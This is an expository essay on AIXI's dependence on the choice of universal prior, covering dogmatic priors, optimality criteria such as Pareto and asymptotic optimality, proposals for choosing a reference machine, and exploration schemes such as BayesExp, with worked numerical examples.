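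The two levers show how the prior affects the ranking. The left lever always gives 0.5, while the right lever gives 1 under program R1 and 0 under program R0.

| Policy | Score if R1 has 80% of the weight | Score if R1 has 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the left lever | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try the right lever, and go back if it gives nothing | 0.85 | 0.4 |

The curious policy is more intelligent under one prior and less intelligent under the other.

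### Three results about the score

Leike and Hutter prove that, even if the prior used for scoring is fixed, a bad choice of AIXI's own prior can bring its score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible one. No program can follow the reward-minimising policy exactly, but a program can store that policy's actions for the first ten steps in a table and do anything after that. With discount factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, this program scores within 1/1,024 of the minimum. A dogmatic prior can then make AIXI imitate the program until the remaining rewards are too small to matter.

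Now suppose we fix AIXI, and someone else chooses the prior used for scoring. They can bring AIXI's score close to 0. Leike and Hutter use an environment ν in which the first action decides everything. Action α leads to heaven and action β leads to hell. They give ν nearly all the weight:

ξ′ = 0.999 × ν + 0.001 × ξ

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps a thousandth of its old weight. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 under ξ but begins with β, and another scores 0.1 under ξ but begins with α.

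| First action | Score under ξ | Score under ξ′ |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.9 | 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 |
| α | 0.1 | 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.9991 |

To give a particular AIXI a score below 0.001, we look up its first action and make that action lead to hell. Every policy that starts differently then scores above 0.999. Leike later added that the gap between these scores exists only for deterministic policies. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between α and β scores about 0.5.

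Finally, any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes as close as we like to the top score under some prior. The dogmatic prior does this by lowering the top score. If doing nothing scores 0.2 under ξ, it still scores 0.2 under a prior that is dogmatic about doing nothing, but with a small enough ε no other policy can do noticeably better. The heaven-and-hell environment would instead raise the score of doing nothing to 0.999, though every other policy with the same first action would score just as well.

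This doesn't mean that doing nothing would score well under a prior based on an ordinary programming language. But Legg and Hutter wanted an objective measure. To exclude the strange priors, we would need a standard for what makes a prior bad, and the measure was supposed to provide that standard.

Some critics would object to the weights even if everyone agreed on a reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight.

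### Pareto optimality

We could try to compare policies without averaging. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal under any universal prior. A policy that beat AIXI by this standard would have a higher weighted average, since all the weights are positive, but AIXI already has the highest.

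Unfortunately, every other policy has the property too. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing "buddy environments", which reward a given policy and punish its rivals. Suppose policy π always pulls the left lever, and someone claims that a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must differ after some history, or they would earn the same rewards. Say the rival pulls the left lever twice and then the right one. The buddy environment gives 0.5 at each of the first two steps. From the third step on, it gives 1 per step if the third action was "left" and 0 if it was "right". With the usual discount factors, π earns 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625 and the rival earns 0.375. The rival does worse in this environment, so the claim is false.

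The same construction works against any rival. The environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so a program for it exists even if no program can compute π. Leike extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random, by rewarding an action that π takes more often than its rival does. Excluding complicated environments doesn't help much, because a buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states.

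Hutter also defined a stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality. A policy meets it if, against every rival, its gains weighted by the prior at least equal its losses weighted the same way. This excludes most policies, but Leike shows that it is equivalent to having the highest Legg–Hutter score, so it depends on the prior in the same way.

### Comparing the agent with someone who knows the environment

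A different kind of standard compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. The agent would have to know the environment in advance to match that policy from the first step, so the standard has to allow it time to learn.

Regret is the total reward the best policy would have collected so far, minus the agent's expected total. Leike gives a simple reason why no agent can meet a standard that requires regret per step to shrink towards zero in every computable environment. In one environment, action α leads to hell and β to heaven, and in another they are swapped. After 1,000 steps, an agent that chose α has a regret of 1,000 in the first environment and 0 in the second. An agent that tosses a coin to choose has a regret of 500 in both. The agent can't make up for its first action later, so its regret per step never falls in at least one of the environments.

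Asymptotic optimality forgives such mistakes by comparing values from the agent's current position. At each step, we take the highest value that any policy could still achieve in the true environment and subtract the value of the agent's own policy. Both values count only future rewards, rescaled so that discounting doesn't make the difference vanish by itself. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions:

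- A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment in the class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps over all steps so far goes to zero.

For example, suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If each discount factor is half the one before, the gap is at least 1/2 at each of these steps, so it does not converge to zero. But the mistakes become rarer, and after 1,024 steps the average gap is only about 1 per cent. The agent therefore meets the weak condition but not the strong one.

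Neither definition mentions a prior, so both are attractive standards for judging one. They are also very demanding. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Suppose that in one environment going up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually avoid long stretches of going down. In another environment, identical until then, a long enough stretch of going down unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never goes down for long enough to discover this, so it is not strongly optimal there.

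Leike and Hutter still listed the strong version as impossible in 2015. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that achieves it by deciding at random when to explore, provided that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. The probability that it explores can shrink to zero while it still explores infinitely often. No computable deterministic policy can achieve even the weak version, for much the same reason that Putnam gave about predictors. We can construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the policy's and 0 otherwise, so the gap is always 1.

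### Why AIXI fails the weaker test

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Orseau disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). Leike's version of the proof starts with an environment where staying at home gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The agent can also leave on an expedition, which brings no reward and takes up nearly all of the future, as weighted by the agent's discounting. Later expeditions are longer, so leaving at step t is worth at most 1/t.

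Suppose this environment is the true one and AIXI's prior gives it a weight of 0.01. Its weight never falls, because the environment predicts everything that happens with certainty. AIXI therefore always values staying at home at 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 or more. If AIXI kept leaving on expeditions forever, it would learn to predict the value of its own policy correctly, which is close to zero at the start of late expeditions. Eventually its estimate would drop below 0.005 and it would prefer to stay at home, so AIXI must stop exploring at some step.

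A second environment can be identical up to that step but give a reward of 1 forever if the agent leaves home afterwards. AIXI can't tell the two apart, so it stays at home and gets 1/2 at every later step when it could have had 1. The average gap therefore approaches 1/2. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent judges its current policy good enough and expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain.

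Orseau's result covers every universal prior, although Meulemans and colleagues attribute AIXI's failure to a bad one. A more natural reference machine wouldn't change the result, so weak asymptotic optimality can't distinguish ordinary priors from dogmatic ones. A dogmatic prior can stop the agent from exploring at all, whereas an agent with an ordinary prior may explore a great deal before it stops, but the definition doesn't depend on how long the agent explored.

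### Falling into a trap

An agent can also meet the standard and still do badly. In the earlier environment where one action leads to heaven and another to hell, an agent in hell gets 0 forever, but so would any other policy from that position. The gap is therefore zero, and the agent counts as optimal from the second step on. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out this problem when they introduced the definitions, and they thought it unavoidable for learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

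Worse, the standard pushes agents towards traps. It requires an agent to find large rewards in every environment, and the agent can't rule out that a dangerous-looking path leads to one without trying it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a version of this. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward at every step, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent causes every possible event to happen unless the event becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities with some fixed chance of causing it.

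One such event is the agent's own destruction. If each opportunity carries a 1 per cent risk, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 of them and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunities run out, and Cohen and colleagues call an agent with none left incapacitated. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that a person would have to lose a great many ordinary abilities before self-destruction became impossible, since even a pen can be dangerous. By this standard, a prior has a fault if it keeps an agent away from a real cliff so that the agent never checks what is at the bottom.

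Leike also objects that asymptotic optimality does not depend on performance over any finite period, so an agent can waste its first million steps and still qualify, even though discounting puts most of the weight on the early steps. He nevertheless considers it the only standard on the list that is objective, achievable and not met by every policy. He leaves open what a good standard would be.

### A relative theory, or a promise kept

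Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. AIXI's remaining optimality results are either trivial or depend on the choice of machine, so calling it the most intelligent agent makes no sense without specifying the prior.

Genewein, Hutter, Legg, Orseau and colleagues present the same facts more calmly in a 2026 paper. They say AIXI is optimal in the "precise sense" that it maximizes expected reward under its own prior, so on their account the bad priors don't contradict its optimality. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) similarly points out that Solomonoff's error bounds for prediction are always finite but can be arbitrarily large, so his guarantees are compatible with arbitrarily poor decisions.

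This is a fair description of what the theorems say, but Hutter once hoped for more. Leike quotes a claim from Hutter's 2005 book, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", and regards the new results as a serious challenge to it. The two conclusions agree about the mathematics but differ over whether being optimal under a stated prior is much of an achievement, which depends on the prior. Every computable policy is close to optimal under some prior, so knowing that an agent is optimal under its own prior tells us little about the agent.

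Genewein and colleagues answer that Solomonoff's weights aren't arbitrary, because they follow from first principles in algorithmic information theory. Those principles support giving short programs more weight, but they don't determine which universal machine to use. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also comes from a universal machine, so the same argument would support it. Genewein and colleagues concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours.

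### What "bad" means on each reading

A policy's score depends on the weights given to environments, so what a low score means depends on what those weights mean. If there are facts about how plausible each environment is before any evidence, one prior is the right one to score with. A dogmatic AIXI that scores near the minimum under that prior is then objectively bad, and the priors under which doing nothing scores very well are mistaken. We would still have to find the right prior before we could calculate any policy's score.

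If only one world is real and we judge a prior only by its results, whether the prior is bad depends on which world that is. If leaving the policy really does lead to permanent punishment, the dogmatic agent does well, and an agent that tries the other lever loses everything. If all worlds are real to different degrees, a bad prior makes the agent earn less of the reward that exists overall. That is an objective fault, though nobody can measure it.

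On the caring reading, a score measures how much good a policy does according to the scorer's own concerns. AIXI scores near zero under some priors because some possible people care almost exclusively about worlds where its first action is a disaster. A designer who calls the dogmatic prior bad means that she doesn't share the concern for the punishing environment that it represents. AIXI is a relative theory, but that isn't a defect on this reading, since someone with other aims would reject even a good plan.

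Strict subjectivists can reach the same conclusion without mentioning values. If the designer is nearly certain that the right lever gives far more reward than the left one, by her own probabilities the dogmatic agent will miss most of the available reward. That is a good reason not to build the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent's prior is irrational.

She has even less to object to if she judges the prior by the agent's betting odds. The agent's bets on what it will observe are as good as those of an agent with the ordinary prior. A bet on its strange belief about the right lever is void unless the agent pulls that lever, which it never does, so nobody can win money by betting against the belief.

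## Repairing the prior itself

The dogmatic agent applies Bayes's rule correctly and takes the action with the highest expected reward, so the fault is probably in its prior. Dai reached this conclusion in 2015, in the discussion of Armstrong's example. He thought that similar examples would exist for updateless decision theory, so he blamed the assumption that any universal prior is good enough for making decisions, rather than AIXI's design.

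The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 gives its punishing environment a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.05. An updateless agent would keep these weights forever and compare whole policies. If always pulling the left lever is worth 0.2 in both, that policy has a weighted value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.11. A policy that starts with the right lever earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its weighted value is at most 0.05. The agent therefore keeps pulling the left lever, as AIXI does.

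### A correct prior, or the right one for someone

Dai wanted an ordinary expected utility maximiser with a prior that is better than universal, so that it explores, or avoids exploring, in ways we would find reasonable. Making the agent always more cautious or always more curious wouldn't work, because one bad prior can make AIXI explore too little and another can make it explore too much. He hoped to find the correct prior. If there is none, he suggested, there may still be "the right prior for me", which someone could extract from a person and build into an AI.

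The participant he was arguing with preferred this second idea but warned that the prior and the utility function are hard to tell apart, since only their product affects an agent's choices. Anyone who tries the extraction could therefore count the same preference twice. Suppose a designer thinks worlds X and Y are equally likely but cares twice as much about X. Her choices would be the same if she cared about both equally and her prior gave X a weight of 2/3 and Y a weight of 1/3. An engineer who builds in those weights and also doubles the rewards in X gives X four times the influence of Y, when the designer wanted twice.

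The same participant pointed out that a formula for the right prior wouldn't be enough. A real AI couldn't calculate it exactly, so it would start from a version blurred by its own uncertainty about mathematics. (His alternative was a learning phase in which people force the agent to explore.)

### The reply that no prior is correct

Others in the discussion denied that there is anything to find. One argued that we live in only one universe, and a prior is better the more probability it gives to this universe. We could compare priors by how well they fit the data, but we would need a prior over priors to weigh the results. This participant would start from simple LISP programs and expect a little evidence to shift weight to any better prior.

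However, that standard gives no reason to reject the dogmatic prior. The participant proposed scoring a reasoner by the product of the probabilities it gave to everything that happened, with higher scores being better. While the dogmatic agent follows its policy, it makes the same predictions as an agent with the ordinary prior, so its score changes at the same rate.

The point about a prior over priors is stronger. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate it with a function f that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. We have observed f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to know f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, fits the same three observations and gives 9. Of the 19^16 functions that fit, exactly one nineteenth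 give each possible value of f(0), so someone who began with equal weights on all functions has learned nothing about f(0).

Looking back at earlier problems doesn't help, because learning which functions tend to occur is a learning problem with the same structure. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with one of these functions. Each day a number x comes up, and only the creatures whose function returns x survive. After three days, every survivor is right about 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 lives through the fourth day, the same rate we would expect from guessing.

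Theorists call results like this "no free lunch" theorems, and Sterkenburg treats them as machine learning's counterpart to the view that there is no universal prior. They show that past success can't identify the correct prior, since success counts as evidence only for someone who already has suitable weights, but they leave open whether a correct prior exists. The calculation gives every function the same weight, and someone who believes in intrinsic plausibility would say that f(x) = x deserved more from the start.

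### Trusting an ordinary language

Meulemans and colleagues call weights based on Kolmogorov complexity a natural choice for AIXI, which leaves only the universal machine to choose. In practice, many people would choose an ordinary programming language with nothing strange built into it.

There is a rough argument that this excludes the dogmatic prior. In Leike's version of the construction, every environment has a copy that behaves identically until the agent deviates from policy π and then gives no reward. On an ordinary machine, the program for such a copy consists of the original program, a program for π, and code that cancels the reward once the agent's actions differ from π's. Suppose this code takes 30 bits. The weights of the programs for all policies add up to at most 1, so all the copies together have at most 2^(−30), or about a billionth, of the weight of the originals. The ratio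 for a given π stays the same while the agent follows π. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 needs copies with about ten times the weight of the originals.

This covers only threats that someone could add to an existing program, not short programs that happen to describe a bad outcome, such as the earlier program with a worthless right lever.

We could try to balance such programs by symmetry. Leike and Hutter mention a proposal by Shane Legg and Joel Veness to use a symmetric prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to build such a prior is to give every environment the same weight as a copy in which each reward r becomes 1 − r, so that every hell has an equally probable heaven.

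Symmetry fails as soon as the agent can tell the twins apart. Suppose that in environment E the left lever always gives a reward of 0.2, and pulling the right lever makes every reward 0 from then on. In the twin, the left lever gives 0.8, and pulling the right lever makes every reward 1 from then on. The prior splits nearly all its weight equally between E and its twin, and the discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Pulling the right lever first is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Pulling the left lever first reveals which environment is real, so the agent can keep pulling left in E and switch to the right lever in the twin, which is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.55. The agent therefore pulls the left lever. If it receives 0.2, this rules out the twin, E has nearly all the remaining weight, and the agent never pulls the right lever.

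The choice of language also remains a problem. A commenter in another online discussion guessed that any machine that looked simple to them would be within a few thousand bits of the right Solomonoff prior, "whatever that means". That is probably true of most machines people would call simple, but a 20-bit compiler is enough to produce a dogmatic prior with ε at one in a million.

Someone else in that discussion hoped to remove the bias by allowing only a minimal set of instructions, such as NAND, a logical operation from which we can build all the others. The reply was that a universal machine could have a gigabyte-long code for NAND and very short codes for things we find complicated. So a minimal instruction set looks unbiased only if we already consider its instructions simple.

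### Requiring short compilers

In 2005, Hutter suggested a way to rule out such machines. We choose a reference machine and accept another machine only if it has a short compiler on the reference machine, meaning that the reference machine needs only a few extra bits to run the other machine's programs. Leike and Hutter consider also requiring the reverse, that the reference machine has a short compiler on the other machine. The aim is to stop anyone from giving complicated and unusual environments very short programs.

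Whether this excludes the dogmatic prior depends on the limit. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine can run ordinary programs after reading 4 extra bits, so it easily meets the reverse requirement. Hutter's test concerns the other compiler, which has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. Suppose the ordinary machine takes 280 bits to describe and the policy and ε take another 20. A limit of 290 bits then excludes the dogmatic machine, but it also excludes every harmless language whose compiler is longer than 290 bits. Raising the limit to 310 bits admits the harmless languages whose compilers fit within it, but also admits the dogmatic machine.

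Now suppose that someone takes the dogmatic machine as the reference and keeps the limit of 290 bits in both directions.

| Reference machine | Candidate | Reference on candidate | Candidate on reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Dogmatic | 4 bits | 300 bits | Excluded |
| Dogmatic | Ordinary | 300 bits | 4 bits | Excluded |

The test compares two machines and can't show which of them is at fault, so the choice of a reference machine remains.

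If we require only that all acceptable machines have short compilers for one another, we still have to choose a family of machines, because infinitely many families have that property. For any collection of complicated programs, we can design a language that expresses them briefly, and then design other languages that have short compilers to and from it.

### Letting machines emulate one another

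Compilers may contain more information than a simple limit uses. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), the physicist Markus Müller tried to derive weights for the machines themselves from how easily they emulate one another.

Müller compares an ordinary machine with a bad one that has a million random bits built in. The bad machine prints those bits if its input is 0, and if its input begins with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. It therefore needs one bit to emulate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate it. Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are hard to emulate in general, so someone who built machines at random would rarely end up with an unnatural one.

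To turn this into numbers, he imagines a random walk from machine to machine. A machine that has already read a bit treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so each bit moves the walk to a new machine. A fair coin decides the bit, unless only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, in which case the walk goes there. If the walk spends a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares are called a stationary distribution, and they could serve as weights. Each weight μ(U) would satisfy

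μ(U) = the sum over all machines V of μ(V) × P(the walk moves from V to U)

For example, suppose there are only two machines. At each step, the walk moves from the ordinary machine to the bad one with probability 1/1,000, and from the bad one to the ordinary one with probability 1/2. The weights are stable when equal probability moves each way, so the ordinary machine must have 500 times the weight of the bad one. The two get 99.8 and 0.2 per cent, wherever the walk started. An average of the machines' priors with these weights would then not depend on any particular machine.

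This would have been a good way to exclude the dogmatic prior. The walk could leave a dogmatic machine for an ordinary one after 4 bits, but would need about 300 particular bits to return, so the dogmatic machine would presumably have very little weight. However, Müller's machines print strings and don't respond to actions, so the method would have had to be extended before AIXI could use it.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all machines. He constructed an endless series of universal machines M1, M2, M3, ..., each of which emulates the next on nearly every input. On the few remaining inputs, each emulates a fixed ordinary machine, which keeps every machine in the series universal. If the probability of leaving the series is 1/4 at M1, 1/8 at M2, 1/16 at M3 and so on, a walk that reaches M1 has a 58 per cent chance of never leaving. A walk that never leaves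 keeps moving to later machines, so it doesn't settle into spending a fixed share of its time on each one. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus because each mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

He gives a second proof, which uses renaming. Suppose we apply the same computable permutation to the outputs of every machine, for example by swapping two output strings. This doesn't affect which machine emulates which, so a machine and its renamed version would need equal weights in a stationary distribution. But each machine has infinitely many renamed versions, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1.

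Stationary distributions exist on some restricted sets of machines. But if one set has a stationary distribution, so does the set we get by renaming all its outputs, and Müller sees no reason to prefer either. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine will run into this ambiguity.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that all renamings are equally good. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's example rejected that assumption, holding that there is a true measure of complexity, although we may never know it. On that measure 16 would be simpler than 13, because 16 is 2^(2^2), though the participant doubted that anyone could name an uncontrived language in which 16 is simpler. Even if such a measure exists, we could never find it with Müller's random walk, because exchanging 13 and 16 everywhere leaves the walk unchanged. AIXI can't treat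 rewards as mere names, since it prefers 1 to 0. This preference determines what the rewards mean, but not which environments have short programs.

### Averaging over all machines

If we can't single out a machine, we might treat the machine as another unknown and average over all possible machines. There are infinitely many, so the weights can't all be equal, and someone has to choose them.

Nathan Young proved in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that these weights, which he calls a hyperprior, can reproduce every prior we started with. Conversely, as long as every universal machine gets a positive weight, the average is again a Solomonoff prior on some universal machine, because multiplying positive weights and adding them up gives positive weights.

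The other direction matters more here, since it means that every universal mixture, however bad, is also an average over all machines. Young's theorem is about sequences, but the argument carries over to environments. Take any average c over all universal mixtures, and let ξ′ be a dogmatic mixture. Since c is itself one of the hypotheses that ξ′ covers, it has some positive weight there, say 0.01. Remove half of this weight and scale up the rest, and call the result ξ″. Then

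ξ′ = 0.995 × ξ″ + 0.005 × c

ξ″ still gives every hypothesis a positive weight, so it is a universal mixture too. The right-hand side is an average that includes every universal mixture, and it equals the dogmatic one exactly. Averaging therefore excludes nothing unless we restrict the weights on the machines.

With reasonable weights, though, an average offers considerable protection. Suppose we average only an ordinary machine and one that is dogmatic about the left lever, with ε = 0.1. The left lever gives 0.2, and the ordinary machine's mixture is nearly certain that the right lever gives 1.

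| Weight of the ordinary machine | Weight of the dogmatic machine | Share of the punishing environment | Most that deviating can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 50% | 32% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 90% | 76% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 99% | 89% | 0.11 |

The agent tries the right lever in every row except the last. So a designer who is unsure which of several machines is safe has a good reason to average them. But she has to believe that dogmatic machines don't hold nearly all the weight, and the theorem can't justify that belief.

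Young's hyperprior can also learn, because each data set shifts weight towards the machines that predicted it well. If a suitable machine began with a weight of 1/1,000, the average never falls more than 10 bits behind it over the whole data set. This helps a forecaster, but not the agent in the last row. As long as the agent pulls the left lever, both machines predict its observations equally well, so their weights stay at 1 and 99 per cent.

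Young sees the theorem as a partial answer to Hutter's question of which machines are natural. If some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, it can't be a class that allows arbitrary weights on all universal machines, because that class contains everything.

### Agreeing on a machine

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that someone has to choose. They propose that people agree on a small reference machine as a Schelling point, an option that everyone picks because they expect everyone else to. The machine might come from physics, and its designers could make the constants in the theorems small. Everything else that a reasoner knows goes on a second input tape, called an oracle. (This oracle only stores data. It doesn't answer halting questions.)

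The tape changes which programs are short. The text of *Hamlet* takes a long program on a bare machine, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with a one-line command. Someone who prefers another programming language can put its interpreter on the tape, and programs in that language then need to include only the interpreter's address. If people can't decide between three machines, they can store all three interpreters and lose only a few bits compared with whichever turns out best. But storing more doesn't always help. A library of every possible book wouldn't shorten anything, because a book's address would be as long as its text.

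This proposal rests on the claim that we can't do much better with what we have, not on the claim that the world is simple. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival can beat the resulting predictor by at most the information the rival contains about the data beyond what is on the tape. A program that included next year's sports results would beat it easily, but nobody can write that program this year. They also prove that a method with r bits of new code can't, on average, produce a rival with more than about r bits of such information. This is a better defence of an agreed machine than an appeal to simplicity, because it relies on the limits of the people who choose the machine.

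The theorem doesn't exclude dogmatic machines. It applies only to log loss, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that many real situations require a commitment to one action. A machine that is dogmatic with ε = 0.1 loses at most 4.3 bits to an ordinary one, which is small enough to fit within the theorem's unspecified constants. People would have to exclude the machine by not agreeing on it, and they probably would, since a built-in threat is easy to notice in a very small machine.

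The tape is harder to check. Suppose it holds a detailed simulation of the world in which anyone who deviates from policy π suffers forever, but no version without that threat. Suppose also that a program needs 40 bits to address the simulation and another 30 to remove the threat. The threatening version then has about a billion times the weight of the harmless one, whereas the estimate for an ordinary language favored the harmless one. Whether this happens depends on what people have written and stored.

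Past experience can also be treated as the beginning of the sequence being predicted or put on the tape, and the choice affects the predictions. If a reasoner has seen a long run of zeros, the first method gives a probability for a 1 that approaches zero as the run gets longer. With the second method, the prediction starts afresh, and the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed positive number however long the run was. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend the first method for a low total loss and the second for a separate guarantee in each new task. So a convention would have to specify the machine, the contents of the tape and the treatment of past experience.

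### Keeping only what holds on every machine

Another way to avoid choosing a universal machine is to draw only conclusions that don't depend on the choice. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) discusses a theory of Müller's that takes this approach. Müller describes a person at any moment as a string of bits, and the Solomonoff prior, normalized to add up to 1, gives the chance of each possible next bit. The theory makes only the statistical predictions that hold for every universal machine, provided that the machine stays the same as the string grows.

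Some claims pass this test, such as the claim that the probability of another one approaches 1 on every machine as a run of ones gets longer. Müller also argues that someone with a lifetime of memories should expect ordinary life to continue, rather than expect to dissolve into hot radiation as a Boltzmann brain would, because the ordinary continuation is far easier to compress. McQueen, a philosopher who rejects the theory, objects that the full state of a Boltzmann brain might already contain signs of its chaotic surroundings, which would make its disintegration predictable.

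Strictly applied, the test permits very few claims about any actual person. A person's memories form a finite string, and for every finite string there is a universal machine that makes disintegration the most likely continuation. Müller replies that the predictions concern long strings, and compares this with methods in physics that work when some quantity is small, although nobody defines exactly how small. That is a reasonable way to do physics. But how long a string has to be depends on the machine, so anyone who applies the theory to real memories relies on an informal idea of which machines are reasonable. McQueen and Müller acknowledge that the theory doesn't quite provide concrete numbers.

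For an agent, the test rules out the actions that are optimal under the dogmatic prior, but it also rules out those that are optimal under any other prior. Leike and Hutter showed that, with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. So no first action is best on every machine, and an agent that acted only on machine-independent conclusions would have no reason to choose one action over another.

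A weaker test is more useful: whether the decision stays the same under small changes of machine. Suppose the only hypotheses are R1, the program for a good right lever, and R0, the program for a worthless one, and the left lever gives 0.5. With discount factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, trying the right lever is better whenever R1 has more than a third of the weight. If R1 is 40 bits shorter than R0 on an ordinary machine, it has at least half of the weight on every machine with 20-bit compilers to and from that one, so the agent should try the right lever on all of them. However, this test still requires us to choose a machine from which to measure the 20 bits.

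### Accepting the choice as a value

Dai's view in 2015 made some arbitrariness in the prior easier to accept. He divided most of his confidence between two interpretations of the weights, as degrees of reality and as a measure of how much one cares about each possible world. The participant who wanted to multiply predictions together called the first interpretation incoherent and said the second had nothing to do with probability.

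On the caring reading, a designer can reject the dogmatic prior without finding a natural machine, because she doesn't care ten times as much about one punishing environment as about the whole ordinary mixture. She still has to choose a prior, and that choice depends on her own values.

This reading also clarifies the purpose of the other proposals. A programming language becomes a first draft of her values, which she corrects when she finds a trade-off she wouldn't accept. If several people build an agent together, an average over machines can be a compromise between them, with each machine weighted by how much that person's concerns count. The table above suggests that such a group could include a few people with dogmatic concerns and still get an agent that explores.

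Treating the weights as degrees of concern hardly makes the prior easier to construct, though. Nobody can say how much they care about each of infinitely many environments, so the designer would still depend on some machine for nearly all the weights and could check only a few. She would also have no argument against someone with different concerns. A person who really did care ten times as much about the punishing environment would make no mistake in building the dogmatic agent, even though it would pull the left lever forever.

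## Repairing the agent by making it explore

A single pull of the right lever would correct the dogmatic agent's false belief. A designer could therefore keep an imperfect prior and change how the agent chooses its actions, so that it gathers the evidence that corrects the prior. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which makes early rewards count the most. AIXI has to start collecting them while it still knows little and depends heavily on its prior. If it then stops exploring, the prior's bias remains.

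The easiest way to add exploration is to have the agent sometimes depart from AIXI's policy at random. Suppose it takes the other action at step t with probability 1/t. With two levers, this is enough, because the agent is certain to try the right one eventually. But suppose an action reveals something new only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of trying it at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so on average the agent makes only one such test in its whole life. It has a 29 per cent chance of never making any. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to explain why random exploration fails in general environments, and why most of the agents that succeed there calculate what they could learn.

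### Exploring for information

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) alternates between AIXI and an agent that seeks only information, measured by how much an observation is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. A lever that pays out on the toss of a coin gives a surprising result every time, but an agent that already knows the coin is fair learns nothing from it. An agent that sought surprise instead of information would keep pulling that lever.

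At each decision, BayesExp does the following:

1. It calculates the most information that any policy could be expected to provide within the effective horizon (the steps that carry most of the remaining value).
2. If this is above a threshold, it follows that policy for the whole horizon, whatever the cost in reward.
3. Otherwise, it takes AIXI's action for one step.

The threshold falls slowly towards zero. The agent has to explore for a whole horizon because the best reward may lie at the end of a long path. It also has to explore repeatedly, since the path may open only at a late step.

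Consider the dogmatic agent with ε = 0.1. The left lever gives 0.2, the punishing environment has 91 per cent of the weight, and the ordinary mixture has 9 per cent and is nearly certain that the right lever gives 1. Pulling the left lever provides no information. Pulling the right one would settle which of the two is true, and the expected information is

0.91 × log₂(1/0.91) + 0.09 × log₂(1/0.09) = about 0.44 bits

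If the threshold at step t is 1/√t, it falls below 0.44 at step 6. BayesExp then pulls the right lever, receives a reward of 1 and rules out the punishing environment. If ε is one in a million, the expected information is about 0.00002 bits, and the agent keeps pulling the left lever for about 2.2 billion steps. It eventually pulls the right lever, because its weights don't change during that time and the threshold keeps falling.

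Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal with any universal prior, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy available at each step goes to zero. The proof requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than time. With discount factors of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so exploring for a whole horizon always takes a fixed share of its lifetime. Leike reports that no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal under this kind of discounting.

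BayesExp pulls the right lever even though it is 91 per cent sure that it will lose all future reward by doing so. Leike and Hutter object that the agent has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The punishing environment isn't real in this example, but BayesExp would make the same calculation if it were.

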